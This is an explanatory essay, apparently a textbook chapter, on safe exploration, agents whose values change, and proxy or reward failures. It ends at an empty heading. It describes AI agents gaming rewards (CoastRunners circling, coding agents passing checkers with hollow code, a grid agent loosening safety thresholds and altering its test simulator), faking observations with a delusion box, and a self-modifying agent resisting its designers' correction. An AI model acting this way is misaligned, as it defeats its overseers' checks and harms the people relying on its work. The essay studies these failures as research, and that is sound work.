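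They proved that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to 0, and that in the limit its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both results assume that Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted over time and that the mentor's policy is among those it considers. The probability falls to 0 because Mentee has a finite amount to learn. Its policy ends up at least as good as the mentor's because Mentee comes to predict accurately what following the mentor would bring, so it would notice if it were doing worse.

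The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, and Mentee may end up doing better. But the guarantee compares the two policies from Mentee's current situation, so if Mentee falls into a trap, it can match a mentor who would be just as stuck there. The researchers say that only Mentee's exploration is safe. The agent could still generalise badly and destroy itself while taking an action it expects to yield high reward.

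Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 on three steps out of four and was at least five moves from the start. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 reward per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was, and a human mentor might not.

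Kosoy's agent has a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. An advisor who acts at random qualifies if there are no traps. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. If any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take the next action, the agent treats that action as possibly unsafe and lets the advisor act instead.

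Kosoy proved an upper bound on regret, including any loss from falling into a trap. With regret measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as γ approaches 1, while the number of requests to the advisor grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making 1 − γ sixteen times smaller therefore makes the planning horizon sixteen times as long, halves the regret bound and roughly doubles the number of requests. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

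### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask about every state in advance. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent judges new situations by their similarity to old ones. Each step has some probability of passing without catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Keeping the average risk small isn't enough, because risk builds up over many steps, as it did for the delivery robot that went through the crowd.

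The agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let x be the present situation and x′ an earlier one in which the mentor gave advice. Reusing the old advice now may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres should call for similar treatment if they are alike in other respects.

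Plaut and colleagues proved that, despite this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be solves this problem. If the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent with a mentor can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic. As the time available grows, the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's both approach 0.

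In this algorithm, the agent works out which action an ordinary learning method would choose, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If it finds one, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In their setup, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, their measure of regret counts the whole difference in reward if the mentor ends up somewhere good and the agent in a trap. They proved that average regret per step still approaches 0, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

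Progress may be very slow, however. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bounds on regret and on requests for help over T steps grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)).

Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would involve about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The algorithm also needs an exact measure of how far apart two states are, and the researchers say it isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent data before it starts could reduce requests considerably. Their agent aims only to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's can approach the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor.

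### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be too expensive or absent. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can do nothing instead. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains or follows a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be negative by any amount. The agent knows one familiar situation where the policy's reward is positive, and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation.

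Many standard methods begin by trying every option once. Liaw and Plaut proved that this step alone can cause infinite expected regret. In their example, following the policy yields a reward of 1 − L × distance, and extremely distant situations come up often enough to make the average distance infinite. The agent therefore has to consider how unfamiliar a situation is before it tries anything.

Caution can't help if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose the agent will see T situations, all at distance T. Following the policy might give a utility of 1 every time, or 1 − LT every time. An agent that never follows it could miss a total utility of T, and an agent that follows it even once could lose LT − 1. In both cases the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per step falls to 0.

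In between, the agent can explore outwards. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation, and makes it larger when the agent has more time. The agent abstains outside this region, and inside it follows its policy unless the evidence already shows that doing so is harmful. When situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, average regret approaches 0, but the time this takes rises steeply with the number of features that describe a situation.

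All this assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a surgeon halfway through an operation or a car on a motorway. Another approach gives the agent an explicit safety constraint. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that an algorithm called SOOPER can meet its constraint throughout learning while its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

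An agent can calculate the value of information only for possibilities it has in mind. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer who has grown barley for several seasons and believes they have found the best seed and fertiliser. One year many of the plants are deformed. A neighbour explains that they are infected with a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would protect the next crop. The farmer had never heard of the fungus or the treatment.

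Innes and colleagues argue that the farmer would be unlikely to discover either by continuing to plant. Further harvests could show that something was wrong, but they would mostly improve the farmer's estimates of how seed and fertiliser affect the crop. The farmer can't test fungicide without knowing that it exists.

Asking for help in unfamiliar states might not solve this either. The farmer's initial description of a season includes soil type and rainfall but not temperature. A hot season and a cool one with the same soil and rain would look identical, so an agent that asked only when a season looked unusual would not ask. Mentee avoids the problem in principle because its hypotheses cover every computable environment, including those with the fungus, but no real agent could keep track of all those hypotheses.

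Innes and colleagues built an agent that can add new concepts as it learns. It keeps a model of which factors affect which others. When an expert mentions a factor the model lacks, the agent adds it, revises the links between factors, and reconsiders what the rewards depend on. It can't observe the new factor's past values, so it treats them as unknown. It also prefers the simplest model that fits the evidence and changes its existing beliefs as little as possible. In randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started unaware of factors that policy depended on.

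The researchers limited the task to single decisions with immediate results. They also assumed that the agent's initial list of factors was incomplete but contained nothing false, and that the expert was honest, competent and fully informed about the problem. The expert can offer advice unprompted, which matters because the farmer wouldn't know to ask about fungus. The expert's knowledge matters too, because a neighbour who had never seen the disease couldn't give this advice.

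## Regions that change what the agent values

Learning about the fungus changed the farmer's beliefs, but the farmer still wanted a good harvest. Some regions also change what the agent wants, so the agent may rate a region differently once inside than it did before entering.

Suppose a drug would permanently change an agent's values. These invented figures show how the agent rates its life with and without the drug.

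| When the agent judges | Life without the drug | Drugged life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before taking the drug | 3 | 2 |
| After taking the drug | 1 | 10 |

An agent that judges by its present utility function refuses the drug, because 3 is more than 2. An agent that judges each life by the utility function it would have while living it takes the drug, because 10 is more than 3. This second agent ignores the 1, because it would rate the drug-free life that low only if it had taken the drug.

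The agent could also take a weighted average of the two functions. If the later function has weight w, the drugged life scores 2(1 − w) + 10w, or 2 + 8w. Life without the drug scores 3 at any weight, because an agent that refuses keeps its values. The agent therefore accepts the drug if w is above 1/8.

Counting the later ratings requires a scale common to both rows. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so halving both figures in the bottom row wouldn't change what the drugged agent prefers. But it would raise the threshold from 1/8 to 1/3, and if both figures were divided by five, the agent would never accept. Judging by present utility avoids this problem because it uses only the top row.

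### Addiction

Judging by present utility protects the agent only until it takes the drug. Afterwards, the agent applies the same rule, compares 10 with 1, and stays on the drug. One accidental dose could keep it in the drugged life for good, even if it were free to leave.

This example doesn't capture the many real addicts who wish they could stop. They may have kept their old utility function while the drug made everything else less rewarding, much as long hours spoiled the workaholic's time with family. In that case, the drugged life is worse by the only utility function they have, so their earlier and later values don't conflict. The problem is then ignorance, craving or a lack of foresight.

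*A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986) describes a process that fits both cases. People choose what is best for the moment, given their surroundings and internal state. Their internal state then changes, and the resulting behaviour can be "suboptimal or even anti optimal". As with the caviar eater, each choice may be reasonable when the person makes it, but here each choice can also change the standard the person uses for the next.

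### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An artificial agent might be able to change its utility function directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets utility for winning, but a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. They compare three ways for the agent to judge this command:

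- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. It uses the command, which guarantees it the maximum.
- An "ignorant" agent judges by its present function but doesn't realise that changing the function would change its later moves. It is indifferent, so it might use the command by accident.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its present function and predicts how its altered self would act. It refuses, because that self would no longer try to win at chess.

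Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, any changes it makes to itself will leave its actions just as good by its original utility function. The proof assumes the agent knows what each change would do. It also doesn't account for mistakes in the original function, and the researchers note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct them. Such an agent might also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs.

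In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considers a harsher bargain, the "Simpleton Gambit". If the agent accepts, it gets maximal utility from then on but becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. An agent that judges each step by the utility function it has at that step accepts if the later gain exceeds what it loses now. An agent that judges its whole history by its final utility function always accepts. Heinisch compares the first kind of agent to people who choose bliss over the power to shape their future, especially when they have little of that power.

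### The delusion box

An agent can also change what it observes without changing its utility function. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The program turns the world's real output into what the agent sees. The box passes everything through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

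Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent, which differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Displays the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, preferably soon | Displays the shortest sequence that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays something easy to predict |
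| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently, because the box hides information |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability that the box exists and r the average reward without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), assuming the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5. Ring and Orseau support most of their claims with arguments like this one instead of full proofs.

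Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box to human drug use, except that the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. If the world can also damage the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent still has something to lose. They argue that, in a simplified case, it would then behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

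None of these agents changes its utility function, so judging by present utility isn't enough to keep an agent out of the box. Its utility must also depend on the world, not just on what it observes. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result has the same limit, since the realistic chess player won't rewrite its goal but might tamper with the program that reports who won.

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a remedy in which the agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and its utility depends on the state of the world according to that model. In one example, the agent gets utility for matching its action to a hidden variable, which it has to infer from two others that it can see. The hidden pattern has a 1% chance of being disrupted at each step, so old observations become unreliable. The agent predicts that using the box would cut off new observations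 and make its guesses worse, so it leaves the box alone.

This example is not a general proof. In a perfectly predictable world, the agent would have no use for observations once it had learned the model, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box. The agent also needs to identify the things it values in its model. If its goal is a certain person's health, it has to know which part of the model represents that person.

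Tomasik (2014) applies similar reasoning to a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine that would make people believe that they, their families and the world were perfectly happy. A mother who cares about her children's actual happiness has reason to refuse, because she would no longer be there to look after them. If someone connected her anyway, she would have no complaint once connected. Tomasik suggests that whether an agent deludes itself depends on whether it evaluates an action with the utility function it has before the action or the one it has after, though he calls the argument speculative.

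### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

The drug example assumed that the agent knew how it would rate the drugged life. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* that for some experiences, we can't know this before having them. She starts with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves, she learns what it is like to see red. Until then, she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her.

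Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can know what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely personally transformative. Having a first child, Paul argues, is usually both.

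People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. But a rational choice requires at least a rough value for each outcome, and Paul argues that a childless person can't know the value of being a parent. Choosing by imagining parenthood is therefore not rational, whichever way the person decides. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case, for example, still requires knowing how bad each worst case is.

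The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees. In *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), he repeats his view that people can make this decision rationally. One reason to think so is that an agent can calculate expected utility without knowing what an outcome feels like. The agent that considered an unknown region needed only the probabilities of different rewards. A couple could also ask how parents like them rate their lives and treat the answers as evidence.

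Paul replies that you can't learn from other people's reports what it will be like for you, and that no one can rationally narrow down the range of possible values. The first point is plausible, but the second seems too strong. Someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know what it is like, but has good evidence that they would dislike it. The evidence about parenthood is weaker because parents' experiences vary so much. That makes the decision uncertain, but the couple still has some evidence to base it on.

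Paul's argument also leaves one version of decision theory intact. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that her cases aren't counterexamples to the consistency conditions on preferences. If a utility function only summarises preferences that someone already has, they don't need to discover the right numbers first. Paul challenges the use of decision theory to guide or justify a choice. In her book *Transformative Experience*, she suggests that people can choose a new experience to discover what it is like.

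Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether a person's present or later values should count. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, by Richard Pettigrew, describes people whose present values favour staying childless but whose later values as parents would favour having had a child. When Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt, he came to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves. His book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes giving each self a weight and maximising the weighted average of their utilities.

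Suppose the agent in the drug example also had a past self that rated the drugged life 0 and life without the drug 3. If the past and future selves each have a weight of one quarter and the present self has a weight of one half, the drugged life scores 0 + 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the agent should take the drug. Pettigrew's method allows a lower weight for the future self, but the answer then depends on the weights, which need their own justification.

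The drugged self's approval is also suspect because the drug caused it. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar concern about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but people nudged towards parenthood might approve only because parenthood changed their values. Pettigrew agrees this is a problem and uses his weighting approach to look for a different test. Similarly, the later 10 is weak evidence that taking the drug would be good for the agent.

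### Binding oneself

An agent that judges by its present values may still have to act through a later self that doesn't share them. A reader of Heinisch's essay gives an example in which an agent chooses A or B twice, and its values change between the two choices.

| Moves | Original rating | Rating after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
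| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the coming change plays A, planning to play A again. Its altered self then plays B, and the result is worth −1 by the original rating. An agent that foresees the change starts with B, because its altered self will also play B, and that result is worth 1. If it could force its later self to play A, it could get 10, so it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 9 for a way to do that.

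Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* takes its title from the best-known case. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, which would be fatal. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, so he can hear the song without acting on it. Elster calls this binding oneself, which means making one decision now to make another more likely later. He requires it to work through something outside the person's mind, such as the ropes, so a resolution alone doesn't count.

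Binding is well justified for Ulysses because the song's effect is temporary. Once the ship has passed, he will be glad that he didn't steer towards the Sirens. A person who would permanently enjoy the drugged life would not later agree that avoiding it was right. Binding also stops people from responding to good reasons for changing their minds. A teenager who could bind her adult self to a career might prevent a mistake, but she might also stop the adult from correcting a bad choice she made as a teenager.

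### Carrying out a plan that has become worse

Without ropes, an agent may have to choose to take a step that leaves it worse off. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows why this is difficult. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you would have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to.

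The Bellman equation assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's state and action. This conflict then never arises, because the best policy is also the best choice from every state it reaches. The billionaire, however, pays for an intention, which depends on what you expect to do later. A policy of drinking therefore brings a million dollars and a day's illness, while a policy of not drinking brings nothing, but by the afternoon the only effect of drinking is the illness.

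In the 1990s, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to drink the toxin. In his view, it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin meets this test. But if someone threatens a ruinous fight and their rival attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off than if they had never made it, so Gauthier doesn't require people to carry out every plan that was worth adopting.

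Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that this makes acting on it rational. In an example he adapts from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because taking the drug is rational but the wild things the man does under its influence are not.

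*Levels of Rationality* (2006), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, defends following the whole plan. Chappell distinguishes local rationality, in which each act is judged from the moment of choice, from global rationality, in which it is judged from the perspective of the person's whole life. A globally rational person drinks the toxin because they want to be someone who can earn such rewards. They can still change their plans if they learn something new, but in the puzzle they learn nothing between midnight and the afternoon.

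Chappell also argues that some of Parfit's supposed conflicts between the best act and the best policy aren't real. Suppose a sheriff thinks that torturing a suspect would do more good than harm, but knows that such judgements are usually wrong. The sheriff should take this unreliability into account, which lowers the expected utility of torturing this suspect, so the best act agrees with a policy of never torturing. This argument works only when the conflict comes from unreliable judgement, so it can't resolve the toxin puzzle, where the person knows exactly what drinking the toxin will do.

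Another of Chappell's examples is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who gets $10,000 each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems worthwhile. After a thousand increases, he would be in such agony that no amount of money could compensate. Chappell recommends that the self-torturer choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more increase would look better when he gets there.

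That is sensible advice, but the example doesn't show that maximising utility one step at a time leads to disaster. If every setting had a higher utility than the one before, the last would have a higher utility than the first. But he prefers the first, so no utility function can represent his preferences. He could also compare each setting with no pain at all instead of with the previous setting, which would reveal harm that is hard to notice in small steps.

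Parfit and Gauthier can agree that people are better off being disposed to drink the toxin, but they disagree about whether drinking it is rational. Their disagreement matters in practice only if people can hold themselves to a plan by resolution alone. One reader of Chappell's essay doubts that they can, and Chappell replies that people do it whenever they make promises. But people who break a promise usually feel guilty or lose others' trust, so keeping it is often the better act even at the time. Promises are therefore weak evidence that anyone could drink the toxin with nothing left to gain.

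### When a change of utility helps

Ulysses and the realistic chess player both protect their present values. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argue in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that letting values change can improve results when an agent's beliefs are wrong. In their model, a factory manager divides workers' time between production and maintenance. The manager believes x hours of production yield an output of bx − x², because too much production leaves too little time for maintenance. The manager doesn't know that someone is stealing part of the output.

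Suppose b is 100 and the thief takes 800 units. The true output is 100x − x² − 800, which reaches its maximum of 1,700 at 50 hours. Each period, the manager estimates b from the latest output and chooses the hours that would be best if the estimate were right. The manager eventually settles on 40 hours, which produces an output of 1,600. The estimate of b is then 1,600/40 + 40 = 80, and 40 hours would be best if b were 80. Output matches the manager's prediction, so the manager sees no sign of error.

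Suppose the manager can also come to value production hours for their own sake. The manager values them more when adding hours brings better results than expected, or when cutting hours brings worse results than expected. If the manager starts at 20 hours with an estimate of 50 for b, Cohen and Axelrod's rule leads to about 44 hours and an output of about 1,663. The change in values partly makes up for the false belief, although the manager never discovers the theft. How much it helps depends on the size of the theft and the starting point.

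Success here is measured by output. If it were measured by the manager's satisfaction, a manager could do better just by learning to love long hours, much as the drugged agent scores 10 by its new standard. Sorg and colleagues likewise judged their simulated bird by the worms it ate rather than by its altered reward.

A manager who checked every change of values in advance would reject this one. With b estimated at 80, the manager would expect a move from 40 to 44 hours to cut output from 1,600 to 1,584, but it would raise output to 1,664.

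## How a utility function that fits one domain fails in another

The factory manager started with a sound utility function but a false belief about the thief. An agent's utility function can also be wrong even when its beliefs are accurate. The function may rank every familiar outcome correctly but misrank outcomes in a new domain, as Alice's reward did when her robot reached lava.

A utility function that fits one domain can fail in another in at least four ways. A wider range of options may include a high-scoring outcome that nobody considered. The function may reward steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. The agent may replace the concepts that the function depends on. Or the agent may have learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In each case we can ask whether the agent would do better with a better world model, meaning more accurate beliefs about how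 the world works and what its actions lead to.

### Outcomes nobody considered

Most people take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

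The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. That may be true for boats that follow the course, but the agent didn't have to follow it.

In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky describes how a designer can misjudge what a utility function will lead an agent to do. The designer looks at some options, sees that the one with the highest utility is also a good one, and expects the agent to choose it. But the agent searches a larger set of options, and one of them scores higher and is much worse. In a 2009 talk, for example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much it improves its compression of what it observes, which he expected to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones or zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random until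 the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing.

A single wrong value can be enough to make a utility function fail in a new domain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
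| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent ranks all the available outcomes correctly while a safety lock prevents both trains from turning at once, so it sends both straight on. If someone removes the lock, the agent turns both trains at once and they crash.

Cross and colleagues consider tests that approve an agent if its values match people's in a large enough share of states. They prove that if people rate no state as perfect, any such test that tolerates even one wrong value could approve an agent whose favourite state is the one people like least. For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so an agent could have the right value for more than 99.9% of them and still aim for the worst. The researchers note that this doesn't show how often training would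 produce such an agent, and that the harmful functions in one of their proofs aren't particularly natural.

A utility function that includes everything people value can still fail if it weights those things wrongly. In another of their examples, a restaurant agent cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, its best plan may be to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

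### Goodhart's law

The boat's score is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. The extremal form is the most relevant here. When a proxy is extremely high, the situation may be very different from the ordinary ones in which the proxy tracked the goal.

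Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The essay also mentions the human taste for sugar, which guided people towards nutritious food when sugar was scarce but makes them less healthy now that it is plentiful.

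In the extremal form, the option with the highest proxy score may be the worst choice. In a milder form, called regressional, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The highest-scoring option will then probably turn out worse than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of extremal failure. One is that the proxy is too simple. Suppose a gardener tries doses of fertiliser between 0 and 1 and finds that each unit adds about 9 to growth. The true effect of a dose x is 10x − x², which is almost a straight line over that range. The gardener would predict that a dose of 12 adds 108, but it would reduce growth by 24. The other cause is that the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for but read too low above it, so the same reading can then correspond to much more damage.

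The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy is very wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which, as very large errors become more common relative to very good outcomes, selecting for a higher proxy score first stops helping and then makes the expected outcome worse.

Coding agents provide recent examples. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classes 2,243 runs as extremal failures because the agent produced a "hollow implementation" that satisfied the automatic checker. It also describes how an agent told to maximise test coverage can write tests that run every line of a program without checking its logic.

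### Why competence can make this worse

A better world model would have helped the agent find the lagoon sooner, but it wouldn't have helped the boat finish the race. Marklund and colleagues make this argument about agents that maximise a fixed proxy for good outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A highly capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, then pass the tests by altering the simulator. This would create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

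Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer would need to identify a long list of safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one.

The proof assumes that the worth of one outcome can't be used to infer the worth of any other or, in a second version, of any outcome outside its own group. This is a strong assumption, because people's preferences follow patterns, and a designer who could convey those patterns might need to specify much less. The researchers also proved that a proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting point if something limits how hard the agent pursues it. So the proxy may go from useful to dangerous as the agent gets stronger.

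A better world model does help if the agent treats the proxy only as evidence about something else it values. The gardener values fertiliser only because it helps plants grow, so learning the true curve would lead to a dose of 5. The boat's agent valued nothing except the score, so it had nothing to check the score against.

### Means scored as ends

The targets in CoastRunners lay along the course, so a boat that hit them was usually making progress too. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this change, and would also have prevented the bicycle agent from learning to ride in a loop.

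An agent can also reward a means as an end when nobody intended to reward the means. Suppose an AI assistant sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables more, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. While the menu stays the same, both explanations predict the same choice. But if the person dislikes vegetables and a healthy ice cream becomes available, they would rather have the ice cream, and an assistant that believes the first explanation will keep serving them vegetables.

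Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go with a three-state example. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of moving to a middle state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number, M. After the goal it returns to the common state. The aim is to maximise average reward per step.

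Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 1,000 − 1 = 999. That is about 9.8 per step, the best possible average. Staying in the middle state forever gives −1 per step, the worst possible.

Now suppose the agent uses a proxy that is correct except that it gives 50 for the middle state. By the proxy, a round trip earns 1,050 in 102 steps, or about 10.3 per step, while staying in the middle earns 50 per step. The agent therefore gets within one step of the goal and stays there forever. The reward doesn't even have to be that high. If the proxy is correct for the other two states, the agent will stay whenever the reward for the middle state exceeds

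εM / (1 + ε),

which is about 9.9 here, or less than 1% of the reward for reaching the goal. Moving on is unattractive because the agent would have to spend a long time in the common state before it could collect the large reward again.

The middle state gives a poor reward but has a high value, because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it has the form

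proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is above 0 and at most 1. Value here means expected reward above the long-run average under the best policy. The table sets it to 0 in the common state.

| State | Reward | Value | Proxy when β is 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 979 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999.8 |

A mixture with only 2% value gives the middle state 18.6, well above the threshold, so the agent stays there.

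The main theorem generalises this result. For any fixed β, however small, the agent will stay in the middle state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. According to the proof, an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3 are sufficient. If β is 0.1, for example, an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough.

### Where the confusion comes from

A common way to teach an AI human preferences is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which clip they prefer. The standard method assumes people compare only the rewards within each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone choosing between two cars, for instance, thinks about how well each will age.

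Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares two clips, judging each by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. If both clips start in the same state and last one step, they contain the same reward, so the person's preference depends only on the difference in value between the final states. The learning method treats that preference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state, apart from a constant.

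The learned function then predicts the person's choices between these clips as accurately as possible. It fails when an agent uses it to compare long histories, because it counts the same future reward more than once. In the three-state example, each step in the middle state adds credit for a goal the agent never reaches, so with ε at 0.01, an agent that learned this way would stay in the middle for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned function becomes a mixture of reward and value, but the theorem shows that even a small share of value can be harmful.

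This is likely when the environment has states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states with high value but poor reward that it can visit often. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues give others that seem to have the same features. In one, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on this game in 2018, with a reward learned from people, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

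The stakes are higher in the hypothetical case of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often treat the disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. An AI that learned its reward from professional transcripts might reward itself for each short period of resistance. A cured patient would no longer need the AI and would bring no further reward, so it could score highest by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

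A better world model wouldn't help any of these agents. The agent in the three-state example already has a perfect one, and its policy is optimal for its reward. A better model of how people choose would help, but only while someone is still working out what the reward should be. Even then, Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult.

### Concepts that change

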